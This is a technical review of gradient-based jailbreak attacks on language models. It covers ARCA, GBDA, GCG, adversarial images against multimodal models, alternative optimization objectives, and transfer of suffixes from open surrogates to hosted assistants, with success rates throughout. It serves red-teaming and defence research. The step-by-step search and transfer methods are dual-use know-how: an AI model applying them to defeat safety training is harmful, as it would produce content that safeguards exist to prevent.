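$$\tilde{s}_i(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v \cdot \nabla_{e_{v_j}} \log p(o \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}, v_j, x_{i+1},\dots,x_m),$$

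where $e_v$ is the embedding of $v$ and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are random tokens placed at position $i$. HotFlip takes the gradient only at the current token, and its estimate gets worse for tokens with distant embeddings. Averaging over 32 random tokens gives a better picture of the whole vocabulary. ARCA then runs the model on the 32 highest-ranked candidates, keeps the best and moves to the next position, for up to 50 passes through the prompt. If the target's total probability exceeds 0.5, each of its tokens must also have a probability above 0.5, so the model is certain to produce it.

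ARCA can also search for the output and the prompt together, updating the tokens of both, for example when any toxic continuation will do. The gradient for an output token reflects only its effect on later tokens, so it is zero for the last one. ARCA therefore adds the token's own probability given the text before it, which one run of the model computes for every token in the vocabulary. AutoPrompt, which lacks this term, never found a harmless-looking prompt with a toxic continuation in this test, while ARCA did so reliably.

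GBDA takes a different approach to the fact that text is discrete. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replaced each token with a probability distribution over the vocabulary. If position $i$ gives "film" a weight of 0.7 and "movie" 0.3, the model receives an embedding that is 70% "film" and 30% "movie". These weights can change by any small amount, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them. To keep the mixtures close to real tokens, GBDA adds random noise $g_{i,j}$ to the adjustable scores $\Theta_{i,j}$ and computes the weight of token $j$ as

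$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}.$$

The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the weights approach a random choice of a single token as the temperature $T$ approaches zero. After optimization, the program draws actual tokens from the learned distributions.

Guo and colleagues used GBDA to reduce the accuracy of a GPT-2 model trained to sort news by topic from 94.8% to 6.6%. But GBDA did poorly when Jones and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 generate chosen text with it. They compared ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA on toxic phrases taken from online comments, using prompts of two to eight tokens that could not repeat the target. On three-token phrases, all three methods failed more often than they succeeded. Some of these phrases may be impossible to produce, so the researchers also calculated success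 rates for only the phrases where at least one run of any method had found a prompt. By that measure, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. When the target was a US senator's name, the rates without this adjustment were 72% for ARCA, 58% for AutoPrompt and at most 5% for GBDA.

GBDA did poorly partly because it had to make the model generate an exact phrase, but its starting point and final step also differed from those used against classifiers. Against classifiers, GBDA started near the original text, which was usually close to a text the classifier would mislabel, and it could draw up to 100 samples until one succeeded. To generate chosen phrases, it started from random tokens, and the researchers tested only the most probable token at each position, though they ran eight searches in parallel.

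He and Glass had already found that an attack can fail when a program converts continuous inputs back into words. By adjusting the embeddings directly, they made an Ubuntu dialogue model give 95% of the ordinary replies on their list. When they instead adjusted weights over the vocabulary and pushed each position towards a single word, the rate was 63.4%, and it fell to zero after they rounded those weights to actual words. The differences at single positions were small, but they accumulated as the model processed the sentence. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they solved the continuous version first and then substituted the nearest real words. This approach failed on all 100 texts they tried. Their final method converts back to real words after every step.

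### Thirty tokens against a chat model

An ordinary user of a chat assistant can't choose the tokens immediately before its answer. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote the model's full input as

$$P_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{\text{post}},$$

where $\|$ joins pieces of text, $X$ is the attacker's part and the other two parts are fixed. $P_{\text{post}}$ contains at least the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Jones and colleagues had assumed that $P_{\text{post}}$ was empty.

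The researchers took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of sample dialogues, and cut them off after a random number of rounds. They could add 30 attack tokens before or after the user's question to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens, taken from the list in the ARCA experiments. The models always generated the most likely next token. An attack succeeded if the target phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

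The attacks used what Carlini and colleagues call a harmful-prefix objective. They tried to make the reply begin with the target phrase $t_1,\dots,t_j$, by maximizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} \log p(t_i \mid P_{\text{pre}}, X, P_{\text{post}}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

A single run of the model computes every term. The researchers found that once a model starts writing harmful text, it tends to continue, so an attacker needs to control only the opening. This mattered little in this test, which required only the short phrase, but it would matter to an attacker who wanted a long answer.

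The table gives the success rates, which have reported uncertainties of up to six percentage points.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-2 was not trained as a chat assistant. The paper describes LLaMA as trained to chat but not aligned, and Vicuna as a version of LLaMA further trained to avoid toxic and otherwise harmful output. These descriptions may be inexact, because the appendix's LLaMA link leads to the general release, which is a base model, and its Vicuna link leads to StableVicuna, which was also trained with human feedback. The gap between LLaMA and Vicuna could therefore reflect chat training as well as safety training.

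### Were the models robust or the attacks weak?

A low success rate can mean that no adversarial input exists or that the attack failed to find one. To separate these explanations, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions. They looked for text that almost always leads to the same next token. For example, GPT-2 nearly always predicts "Obama" after "Barack", but it may predict a closing bracket if "The first name [" comes before "Barack". The researchers used brute force to try huge numbers of token sequences in front of each such text, recorded the next tokens that GPT-2 predicted, and chose the rarest as the target. The attack then had to find any sequence that produced this target, even if it differed from the one already found.

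They set the difficulty so that a random sequence would produce the target with a probability of one in a million. The chance that a million independent random tries include at least one solution is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10^6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

A single try fails with probability 0.999999, so the probability that a million tries all fail is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37. With three million tries, the chance of success rises to 95%. Brute force still scores 100% in the table below because the researchers built each problem around a solution that brute force had already found.

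Each problem allowed the attacker between 2 and 20 tokens. Because the attacks did so badly, the researchers also tested them with several times the original number.

| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original problem | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

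ARCA missed almost nine in ten problems that had a solution. But the comparison with a million random tries makes it look worse than it was. With the settings that Jones and colleagues used, ARCA tests 32 candidates per position in each of at most 50 passes, or at most 16,000 texts for a ten-token attack. That many random tries would solve only about 1.6% of the problems. If Carlini and colleagues kept similar settings, the gradients helped ARCA considerably, but it still missed too many solutions for its failures to be informative about the model.

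All the problems used GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks which fail on this easier model are unlikely to succeed on an aligned one. The 8% result on Vicuna therefore can't establish that Vicuna was robust. The test also doesn't prove that Vicuna had a weakness a better attack could exploit, since getting a model to predict a rare bracket differs from overcoming its safety training.

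### Images remove the search problem

Some models accept images as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and another component converts those into embeddings like the ones the language model normally receives for tokens. An attacker who can read the weights can compute gradients with respect to the pixels. Every small change to a pixel gives a valid image, so the search never has to convert an approximate solution into words.

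Carlini and colleagues started from an image of random noise and adjusted it for up to 500 steps, using the same harmful-prefix objective and list of toxic phrases. They attacked LLaMA Adapter, LLaVA and two versions of Mini GPT-4, one with instruction tuning and one trained from human feedback. The attack succeeded every time on all four models. LLaVA needed the smallest image changes, with an average distortion of 0.86, compared with 2.51 to 3.91 for the others. In separate demonstrations, the effect lasted well beyond the opening words. Asked for a nasty letter to a neighbour, a model wrote a polite complaint when shown random noise and a long string of abuse when shown an adversarial image.

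Mini GPT-4 is the most useful comparison, because its developers built it around Vicuna and left Vicuna's weights unchanged. Image training therefore can't have made it vulnerable by damaging Vicuna's safety training. Some embeddings evidently make a Vicuna model produce text that its training discourages.

But the embeddings that come from an image need not match those of any words. He and Glass had found continuous inputs that produced 7.2% of their malicious replies, yet their word-by-word search produced none of those replies from the same kind of model. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text search might make an aligned language model produce harmful output. They based this conjecture on the success of the image attacks and on the failure of text attacks to find solutions known to exist.

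### Weighing the causes

The best-supported explanation is that discrete text is hard to search. ARCA and GBDA missed most of the known solutions on GPT-2, even though it had no safety training. The image attacks kept the same objective and target phrases but used continuous pixels instead of discrete tokens, and they always succeeded. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because an image is also a different kind of input from 30 tokens of text.

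Moving ARCA's tokens from after the question to before it, farther from the answer, lowered the success rate from 61% to 2% on LLaMA and by 17 points on GPT-2. The chat marker at the end seems to have been a smaller obstacle than the question, at least on GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues note that ARCA had succeeded less than 40% of the time in the earlier experiments on toxic phrases, when it controlled every token up to the output. With a marker between its tokens and the output, it reached 84% on the same family of models. This time the attack had 30 tokens instead of at most eight, and the phrase could appear anywhere in the reply, which probably more than made up for the marker.

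Safety training is the most obvious explanation for the drop from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna when the attack came after the question. It can't explain the results when the attack came before the question, because ARCA did slightly better on Vicuna (6%) than on LLaMA (2%). Both attacks were already so weak in that position that safety training had little success left to prevent.

The objective may have made the task harder than necessary. The conversations were harmless and gave the model no reason to produce a toxic phrase, so the attack had to overcome the model's tendency to answer the question as well as any training against insults. The attack also optimized for the phrase only at the start of the reply, although the test accepted it anywhere. Cheng and colleagues had allowed a keyword to appear at whichever position was easiest. An attacker who wants a forbidden request answered can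 include the request in the prompt, which already makes a relevant answer more likely, and optimize for an opening that agrees to help. Carlini and colleagues didn't compare objectives, so the size of this effect is unknown. The image attacks reached 100% with the same objective, so it can't have made the task impossible.

The question stayed open for so long because ARCA, GBDA and the method for finding universal triggers need a model's gradients, and researchers had few aligned chat models with public weights to study before late 2022. Meta released LLaMA in early 2023, and Vicuna followed at the end of March. Jones and colleagues published ARCA that same March, but had tested it on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are not chat assistants. The June 2023 results were therefore an early attempt to attack aligned models with methods designed for other models.

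The tests by Carlini and colleagues also covered only two methods. They left out HotFlip and the search for universal triggers because ARCA generalizes and outperforms both. They also left out AutoPrompt, which had done worse than ARCA on GPT-2. Zou and colleagues later tested AutoPrompt under different conditions and made a Vicuna model output exact strings in 25% of cases, though their own search method did much better.

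## The search method that succeeded in 2023

Zou and colleagues published the search method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in July 2023, a month after ARCA and GBDA were reported to have failed on Vicuna. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, which it improves one token at a time. Almost every part of the method had appeared in earlier work.

HotFlip uses one gradient to estimate how every possible swap would change the loss and, in its simplest form, makes the swap with the best estimate. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for writing prompts that bring out a language model's knowledge, picks one position in the prompt and uses the same kind of gradient to list promising tokens for it. It then runs the model on several of them to choose one. GCG also runs the model to test its candidates, but it draws them from all positions of the suffix at once.

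### One step of the search

Take a harmless request, "Write a haiku about rain". The affirmative prefix would be "Sure, here is a haiku about rain". If $x$ is the whole input, including the suffix and the chat template, and $t_1,\dots,t_H$ are the tokens of the prefix, GCG minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

A prefix with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. The search starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats four operations:

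1. **Compute the gradient.** One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of the one-hot vector at every suffix position. HotFlip also subtracts the current token's derivative, but that number is the same for all candidates at a position and doesn't affect their order.
2. **Make a shortlist.** At each position, GCG keeps the $k = 256$ tokens with the most negative derivatives, which are the ones expected to lower the loss most.
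3. **Draw candidates.** It creates 512 new suffixes. Each differs from the current one in a single token, with a random position and a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. **Test them.** It runs the model on all 512 and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, even if that loss is higher than the previous one.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps. At each step, GCG shortlists 5,120 of them and tests 512 of those. A full search of 500 steps therefore tests 256,000 candidates, fewer than half the number needed to try every swap in a single step.

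The test in step 4 is necessary because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token, as *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) notes.

### What GCG kept from classifier attacks

GCG uses the gradient-ranked token swap from HotFlip, but without the rules that attacks on classifiers needed to preserve the meaning of the text, such as synonym lists, part-of-speech filters and similarity thresholds. It leaves the request intact and changes only a suffix added to it, so the suffix can contain almost any tokens. The attack's target is a phrase of several tokens instead of a single label.

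Zou and colleagues suspect that these old rules partly explain why nobody had found such an attack sooner. Research on adversarial text had concentrated on classifiers, where the main difficulty was keeping the altered text close to the original. Changing a classifier's label with nonsense text doesn't prove much, so researchers had little reason to search for such text.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) notes a drawback of this freedom: GCG's suffixes have high perplexity, meaning that a language model finds them very improbable as text, so filters can easily flag them. Some suffixes are partly readable, though. One that Zou and colleagues found included a request to restate the first sentence with the word "Sure", which is close to what the loss rewards.

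### Four search methods with one objective

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, giving each method 20 tokens and 500 steps to make a model output an exact harmful string. PEZ stores a continuous embedding for each position. At each step, it rounds these embeddings to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the continuous embeddings. It rounds them once more at the end.

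| Search method | Vicuna-7B, exact output | Vicuna-7B, loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact output | Llama-2-7B-Chat, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |

If these losses are averages per token, GCG's loss of 0.1 on Vicuna corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.90, and AutoPrompt's loss of 0.5 corresponds to 0.61. These probabilities multiply across a string, so a moderate difference in loss can produce a large difference in exact matches.

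The main difference between the two methods is that AutoPrompt chooses a position before it looks for a swap. Suppose the current loss is 2.00, the best swap at position 4 would lower it to 1.97, and the best at position 13 would lower it to 1.60. If AutoPrompt has chosen position 4, it can lower the loss by at most 0.03 in that step. GCG tests about 25 candidates at each position, so it may find the better swap at position 13.

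Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same settings, which may have put AutoPrompt at a further disadvantage. AutoPrompt's shortlist of 256 tokens at a single position gives only 256 different candidates, so at least half of a batch of 512 must be repeats. GCG draws its batch from 5,120 possible swaps and gets few repeats. Part of GCG's advantage may therefore come from testing more distinct candidates rather than from spreading them across positions.

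The comparison with PEZ and GBDA is less even. Both optimized 16 sequences in parallel for 500 steps. If each sequence needs one forward and one backward pass per step, that makes 8,000 of each. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total equals about 24,000 forward passes, about a tenth of what GCG used. Using less computation may partly explain their scores of zero.

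### Separating the ingredients

Zou and colleagues credit their success to combining the affirmative prefix, the search over all positions, and training on several prompts and models. The comparison with AutoPrompt isolates the effect of the search reasonably well, because both methods used the same objective, suffix length and number of model runs.

The effect of the objective is harder to isolate. In June, Carlini and colleagues tried to make the model produce a toxic phrase after a harmless conversation. The July attack used a prompt containing a harmful request and tried to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to fulfil it. The two studies also used different search methods, suffix lengths and definitions of success, and probably different versions of Vicuna. The rise in success on Vicuna from 8% with ARCA to 99% with GCG therefore can't be attributed to the new search alone.

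AutoPrompt, already three years old, reached 95% on the July task, which suggests that the change of task accounts for much of the rise. GBDA, which both studies tested, gained little from the easier task. Its success rate on Vicuna was 1% in June, with the attack tokens after the question, and 4% in July. The choice of search method mattered more on Llama 2 than on Vicuna, with AutoPrompt reaching 45% and GCG 56%. Neither study tested ARCA on the July task or GCG on the June task, so the effect of the search method can't be separated from that of the task.

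To train on several prompts, GCG looks for one suffix $s$ that minimizes the total loss over $m$ requests,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j(x^{(j)} \oplus s),$$

where $x^{(j)} \oplus s$ is request $j$ followed by the suffix. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all those already included. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than using all the requests from the start. Before adding up the gradients, the program limits their length so that no single request dominates.

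On Llama 2, a single GCG suffix trained on 25 requests succeeded on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 56% when GCG made a separate suffix for each request. AutoPrompt's rate instead fell from 45% with separate suffixes to 35% on new requests with a shared one. GCG's gain may also be partly due to more computation, since the search tests each candidate on up to 25 requests, though a single search covers all of them.

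The searches behind these results each used only one model. Training on several models was meant to find suffixes that also worked on models outside the search.

### Wider comparisons of the search methods

*HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. The researchers adapted AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA and the universal-trigger search to GCG's setting, so each searched for a suffix that would produce an affirmative answer. A trained classifier counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to carry out the harmful request, even if the answer contained mistakes. The table shows the success rates on the benchmark's standard requests. Its last row covers the 19 models on which the researchers ran all of these searches.

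| Model | Request alone | PEZ | GBDA | Universal triggers | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 7.0% | 9.5% | 8.5% | 5.5% | 67.0% | 79.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 18.2% | 16.3% | 19.5% | 75.5% | 90.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Average of 19 models | 29.6% | 32.2% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 54.9% | 69.1% |

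PEZ, GBDA and universal triggers raised the success rate only three to six points above that of the request alone. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful output, so it refused little and all the methods look strong on it. An average over many models can therefore make a weak attack look more effective than it is. The researchers left out ARCA because its published code gave poor results for targets longer than a few tokens.

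*Claudini* (2026) tested the searches without any harmful content or refusals. Each of 33 methods had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output ten random tokens. The researchers removed most of the components that other teams had designed specifically for jailbreaks and limited every method to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that allows about 550 steps of GCG with 512 candidates per step.

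Averaged over five models, the final loss was 4.43 for GCG, 7.11 for ARCA, 8.23 for universal triggers, 9.24 for AutoPrompt, 11.01 for GBDA and 11.21 for PEZ. GCG therefore kept its lead over the older methods when all of them had equal computation and a neutral target. However, ARCA reached a lower average loss than GCG on both of the Gemma models, Google's open family, though ARCA's results varied widely between targets.

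Later methods have also weakened the case against continuous relaxation, the approach behind GBDA. Two relaxation methods from 2024, PGD and ADC, had average losses of 4.44 and 4.47, practically the same as GCG's. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 write and test new search algorithms in a loop. The two best, one of which was built on ADC, had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best existing method after automatic tuning. GBDA's failures in 2023 were therefore due to that algorithm and its settings, and don't rule out continuous relaxation.

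A method that does well on the random-token test won't necessarily be good at jailbreaking, and vice versa. *SlotGCG* (2026) places attack tokens at vulnerable positions throughout the prompt instead of only at the end. This raised GCG's success on Llama-2-7B from 52% to 80%, but SlotGCG did slightly worse than PEZ on the random-token test. That test had no request to insert tokens into, so the researchers had to convert SlotGCG into a suffix attack, which removed much of its advantage.

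### Is the affirmative prefix a good objective?

GCG's loss measures only the probability of the answer's opening. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested how well this probability predicts a harmful answer. They ran GCG on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and labelled 800 answers by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, realistic and on topic. By this standard, roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model.

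When the attack failed, Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, but after the affirmative opening it almost always gave an incomplete answer or one that didn't do what the request asked. In one example, the model began with the target phrase and then answered as if the request were about gardening. When the search reached a lower loss, refusals became less common and these other failures more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

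To rule out a weak search as the cause, Zhu, Amos and colleagues wrote the affirmative prefix into the model's answer and let the model continue, which has the same effect as reducing the loss to zero. The success rate was not much higher than with GCG, so even a perfect search for this prefix would often have failed.

The prefix can also be unnecessarily hard to produce. Llama 3 often begins its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When the researchers shortened "Sure, here" to "Here" in the target, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. They then generated many candidate openings with models that don't refuse, and selected those that the target model found likely and that usually led to a full harmful answer. The search can aim for several such openings at once by minimizing

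$$-\log \sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid x),$$

where $T$ is the set of selected openings. If two of them have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, they count as 0.5 together, and the search is free to raise whichever is easier. With the new openings, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%. It reached 80% when the search could also replace the request itself.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave up the fixed opening altogether. In one of their examples, GCG made a Gemma model start with the affirmative prefix more than 60% of the time, and the model then continued harmlessly. Their objective is the average score $R(y)$ that a judge model gives to the answers $y$ the target model would write:

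$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(y)].$$

If the judge returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the expected score is the total probability of all harmful answers, which earlier attackers could not compute. Geisler and colleagues estimate it from up to four answers at each step. They weight each answer by its score minus the average score of the others, then search for a prompt that makes answers with positive weights more likely and the rest less likely. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give weights of 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45.

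The affirmative prefix can still serve as one of the four answers, which helps at the start, when the model's own answers are all refusals. With GCG's search otherwise unchanged, the new objective roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Against a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, it raised the rate from 2% to 50%. A search that maximizes a judge's score can exploit the judge's mistakes, so some of the gain may not be real.

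The original objective can fail even when the model answers willingly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used GCG to find universal suffixes for two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models complied, but wrote about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their answers averaged below 0.05 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zou and colleagues had made the target repeat the request to prevent this, but evidently that doesn't always work.

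### Cost and results on newer models

Testing so many candidates makes GCG slow. *HarmBench* reports about 20 minutes per request on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for models with 7 billion parameters. *Claudini* approximates a forward pass as $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Testing 256,000 candidates on a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations if the input and target total 100 tokens.

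Probe sampling reduces this computation by having a much smaller model screen the candidates first. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) instead trains a predictor to replace the gradient computation. But with the usual 512 candidates, the gradient takes less than 1% of the computation in each step, so replacing it can save much only if the search also tests far fewer candidates.

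The amount of computation GCG needs also affects what we can learn from tests on larger models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three models from 2024 and 2025 and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. On harmful programming requests, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%.

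Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but the three models they tested come from different developers and differ in training as well as size. *HarmBench* found no relation between size and robustness within model families, and large differences between families. To save computation, Tan and colleagues used only 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, less than 8% of the total in the original setup, so the 4.0% may partly reflect a weak search.

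*Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B ranging from 23.7% to 88%. The 88% is for the shared suffix, tested on the requests used to find it, so it isn't comparable with rates for suffixes found separately for each request. In the paper's own tests on Gemma and Llama 3.1, GCG succeeded about as often as the unaltered requests. The researchers suggest that their GCG search may have stopped too early, and that developers have probably trained newer models against well-known attacks such as GCG.

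Such training can work against GCG. *HarmBench* trained a Mistral model on suffixes that it kept updating with GCG, and GCG then succeeded on none of the standard requests. But TAP, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language, still succeeded 76.5% of the time.

Some recent open models are still vulnerable to a new GCG search. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GCG made instructions hidden in an AI agent's input succeed 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, but the same attack texts worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues rank GCG among the three most effective of 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models. They took their attack prompts from existing datasets, so their result doesn't measure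 how well GCG would do if it were run anew on each model.

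## Transfer from one generative model to another

GCG needs a model's weights, so an outsider can't run it on the assistants that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host themselves. An attacker can instead run it on an open surrogate model and send the resulting suffix to the target unchanged. Adversarial prompts had already transferred between text generators this way. The trigger that Wallace and colleagues found on GPT-2 also worked on a larger version of GPT-2. About half of the three-token toxic prompts that Jones and colleagues optimized on GPT-2 worked on davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model, according to Zou and colleagues. The prompts in these two cases didn't contain requests that the model should have refused.

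### The original results

To find suffixes that transfer, Zou and colleagues ran GCG on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Vicuna models at once, using 25 harmful requests. Models that divide text into the same tokens have gradients of the same shape, so the program can add them. Two runs from different random starting points gave two suffixes. A third run added two models from Guanaco, another open family. The researchers then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to fulfill the request.

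| Target | Request alone | Better Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | All three joined | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

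The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. The 84% doesn't match the table, and the main text gives different figures again, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. All these rates count a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, as the table's last column does. PaLM 2 also gave eight answers to each prompt, only one of which had to be harmful, so the attack had up to 32 chances per request. No single suffix of ordinary length succeeded on more than 47.4% of requests.

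The suffixes still raised the rate much more than a simple instruction did. Asking the model to start its reply with "Sure, here's" raised it to only 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and 13.1% on GPT-4, and had no effect on the other three models. Joining the three suffixes raised the rate a great deal on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long string and returned a request for clarification.

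Running the search for longer didn't always improve transfer. In the run with all four surrogates, transfer to the closed models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the surrogates kept falling slowly. The later steps seem to have fitted the suffix to quirks of the surrogates. Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so an earlier suffix might have transferred better.

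They suggest that the rate on GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Research on images had found that adversarial examples transfer unusually well between a model and its copies. The low rate on Claude 2 would then partly reflect a poor choice of surrogate. The results for Claude 1 fit this explanation, since adding the Guanaco models as surrogates raised the rate from 2.6% to 37.6%. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model.

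Zou and colleagues proposed testing the explanation by training copies of Claude and GPT-4. In one experiment, they used LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs as surrogates, and the resulting suffixes had the highest average success across a group of closed models. But that average doesn't show whether Claude became easier to attack.

### A test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on 13 open models, including several with more thorough safety training than Vicuna. They ran GCG on the surrogate groups that Zou and colleagues had used and on Vicuna-7B alone, making three triggers for each. They measured a trigger's gain as the success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it, counting negative differences as zero. They judged the answers with Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognize harmful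 content, instead of searching for refusal phrases.

Meade and colleagues tested the adversarial triggers on the 25 requests used to create them, which should have made success easier, but the average gain in attack success was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. The triggers did transfer to some other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, though not from every group of surrogate models.

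The researchers next ran GCG on the resistant models themselves. Triggers made on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. The failure from 7B to 13B looks like strong evidence against transfer, since the two models differ mainly in size. The failure from 13B to 7B mainly shows that GCG had trouble with Llama 2, because the triggers made on the 13B model barely worked on that model either. They gained only 4 points on average there, and two of the three didn't produce a single harmful answer.

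Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues. When they went back to the original requests and test for refusal phrases, they got similar transfer rates on four open models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had sent their preliminary results to OpenAI before publication, so OpenAI may have changed its models in the meantime.

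The two papers also summarize their runs differently. When Meade and colleagues replicated the attack on Llama2-7B-Chat, the best of their three triggers succeeded on 84.6% of the requests used in the search, close to the 88% that Zou and colleagues had reported. The three triggers averaged 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. An attacker who repeats the search can achieve the best trigger's rate, but should expect the average from a single attempt. Meade and colleagues call the method reliable only if most runs find a good trigger, and call transfer consistent only if a trigger works on most other models. They don't deny that some triggers transfer to well-defended models.

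### Learning to refuse and learning to resist

All of the models with an average gain of zero had gone through preference training. Meade and colleagues contrast them with models trained only to imitate good answers, some of which they made themselves from the base version of Llama 2. They trained one, DistilLlama2, on answers written by Llama2-7B-Chat, and another, Saferpaca, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples.

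Without a trigger, the imitation-trained models DistilLlama2 and Saferpaca gave harmful answers to only 0.2% and 2.1% of requests across five sets of harmful requests, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling-7B-β. But GCG overcame the two imitation-trained models' refusals within the first few steps of its search, while it took much longer on Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling. Triggers from other models also transferred more often to some of the imitation-trained models, including Saferpaca.

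DistilLlama2 is the most informative case because it shares its base model with Llama2-7B-Chat and was trained on that model's answers. It learned to refuse as Llama2-7B-Chat does, but did not gain the same resistance to triggers. The wider comparison between models with and without preference training is less clear, since those with it may also have had more safety data or better data. GPT-3.5 is an exception to the pattern, because triggers transferred to it even though OpenAI had trained it on human preferences.

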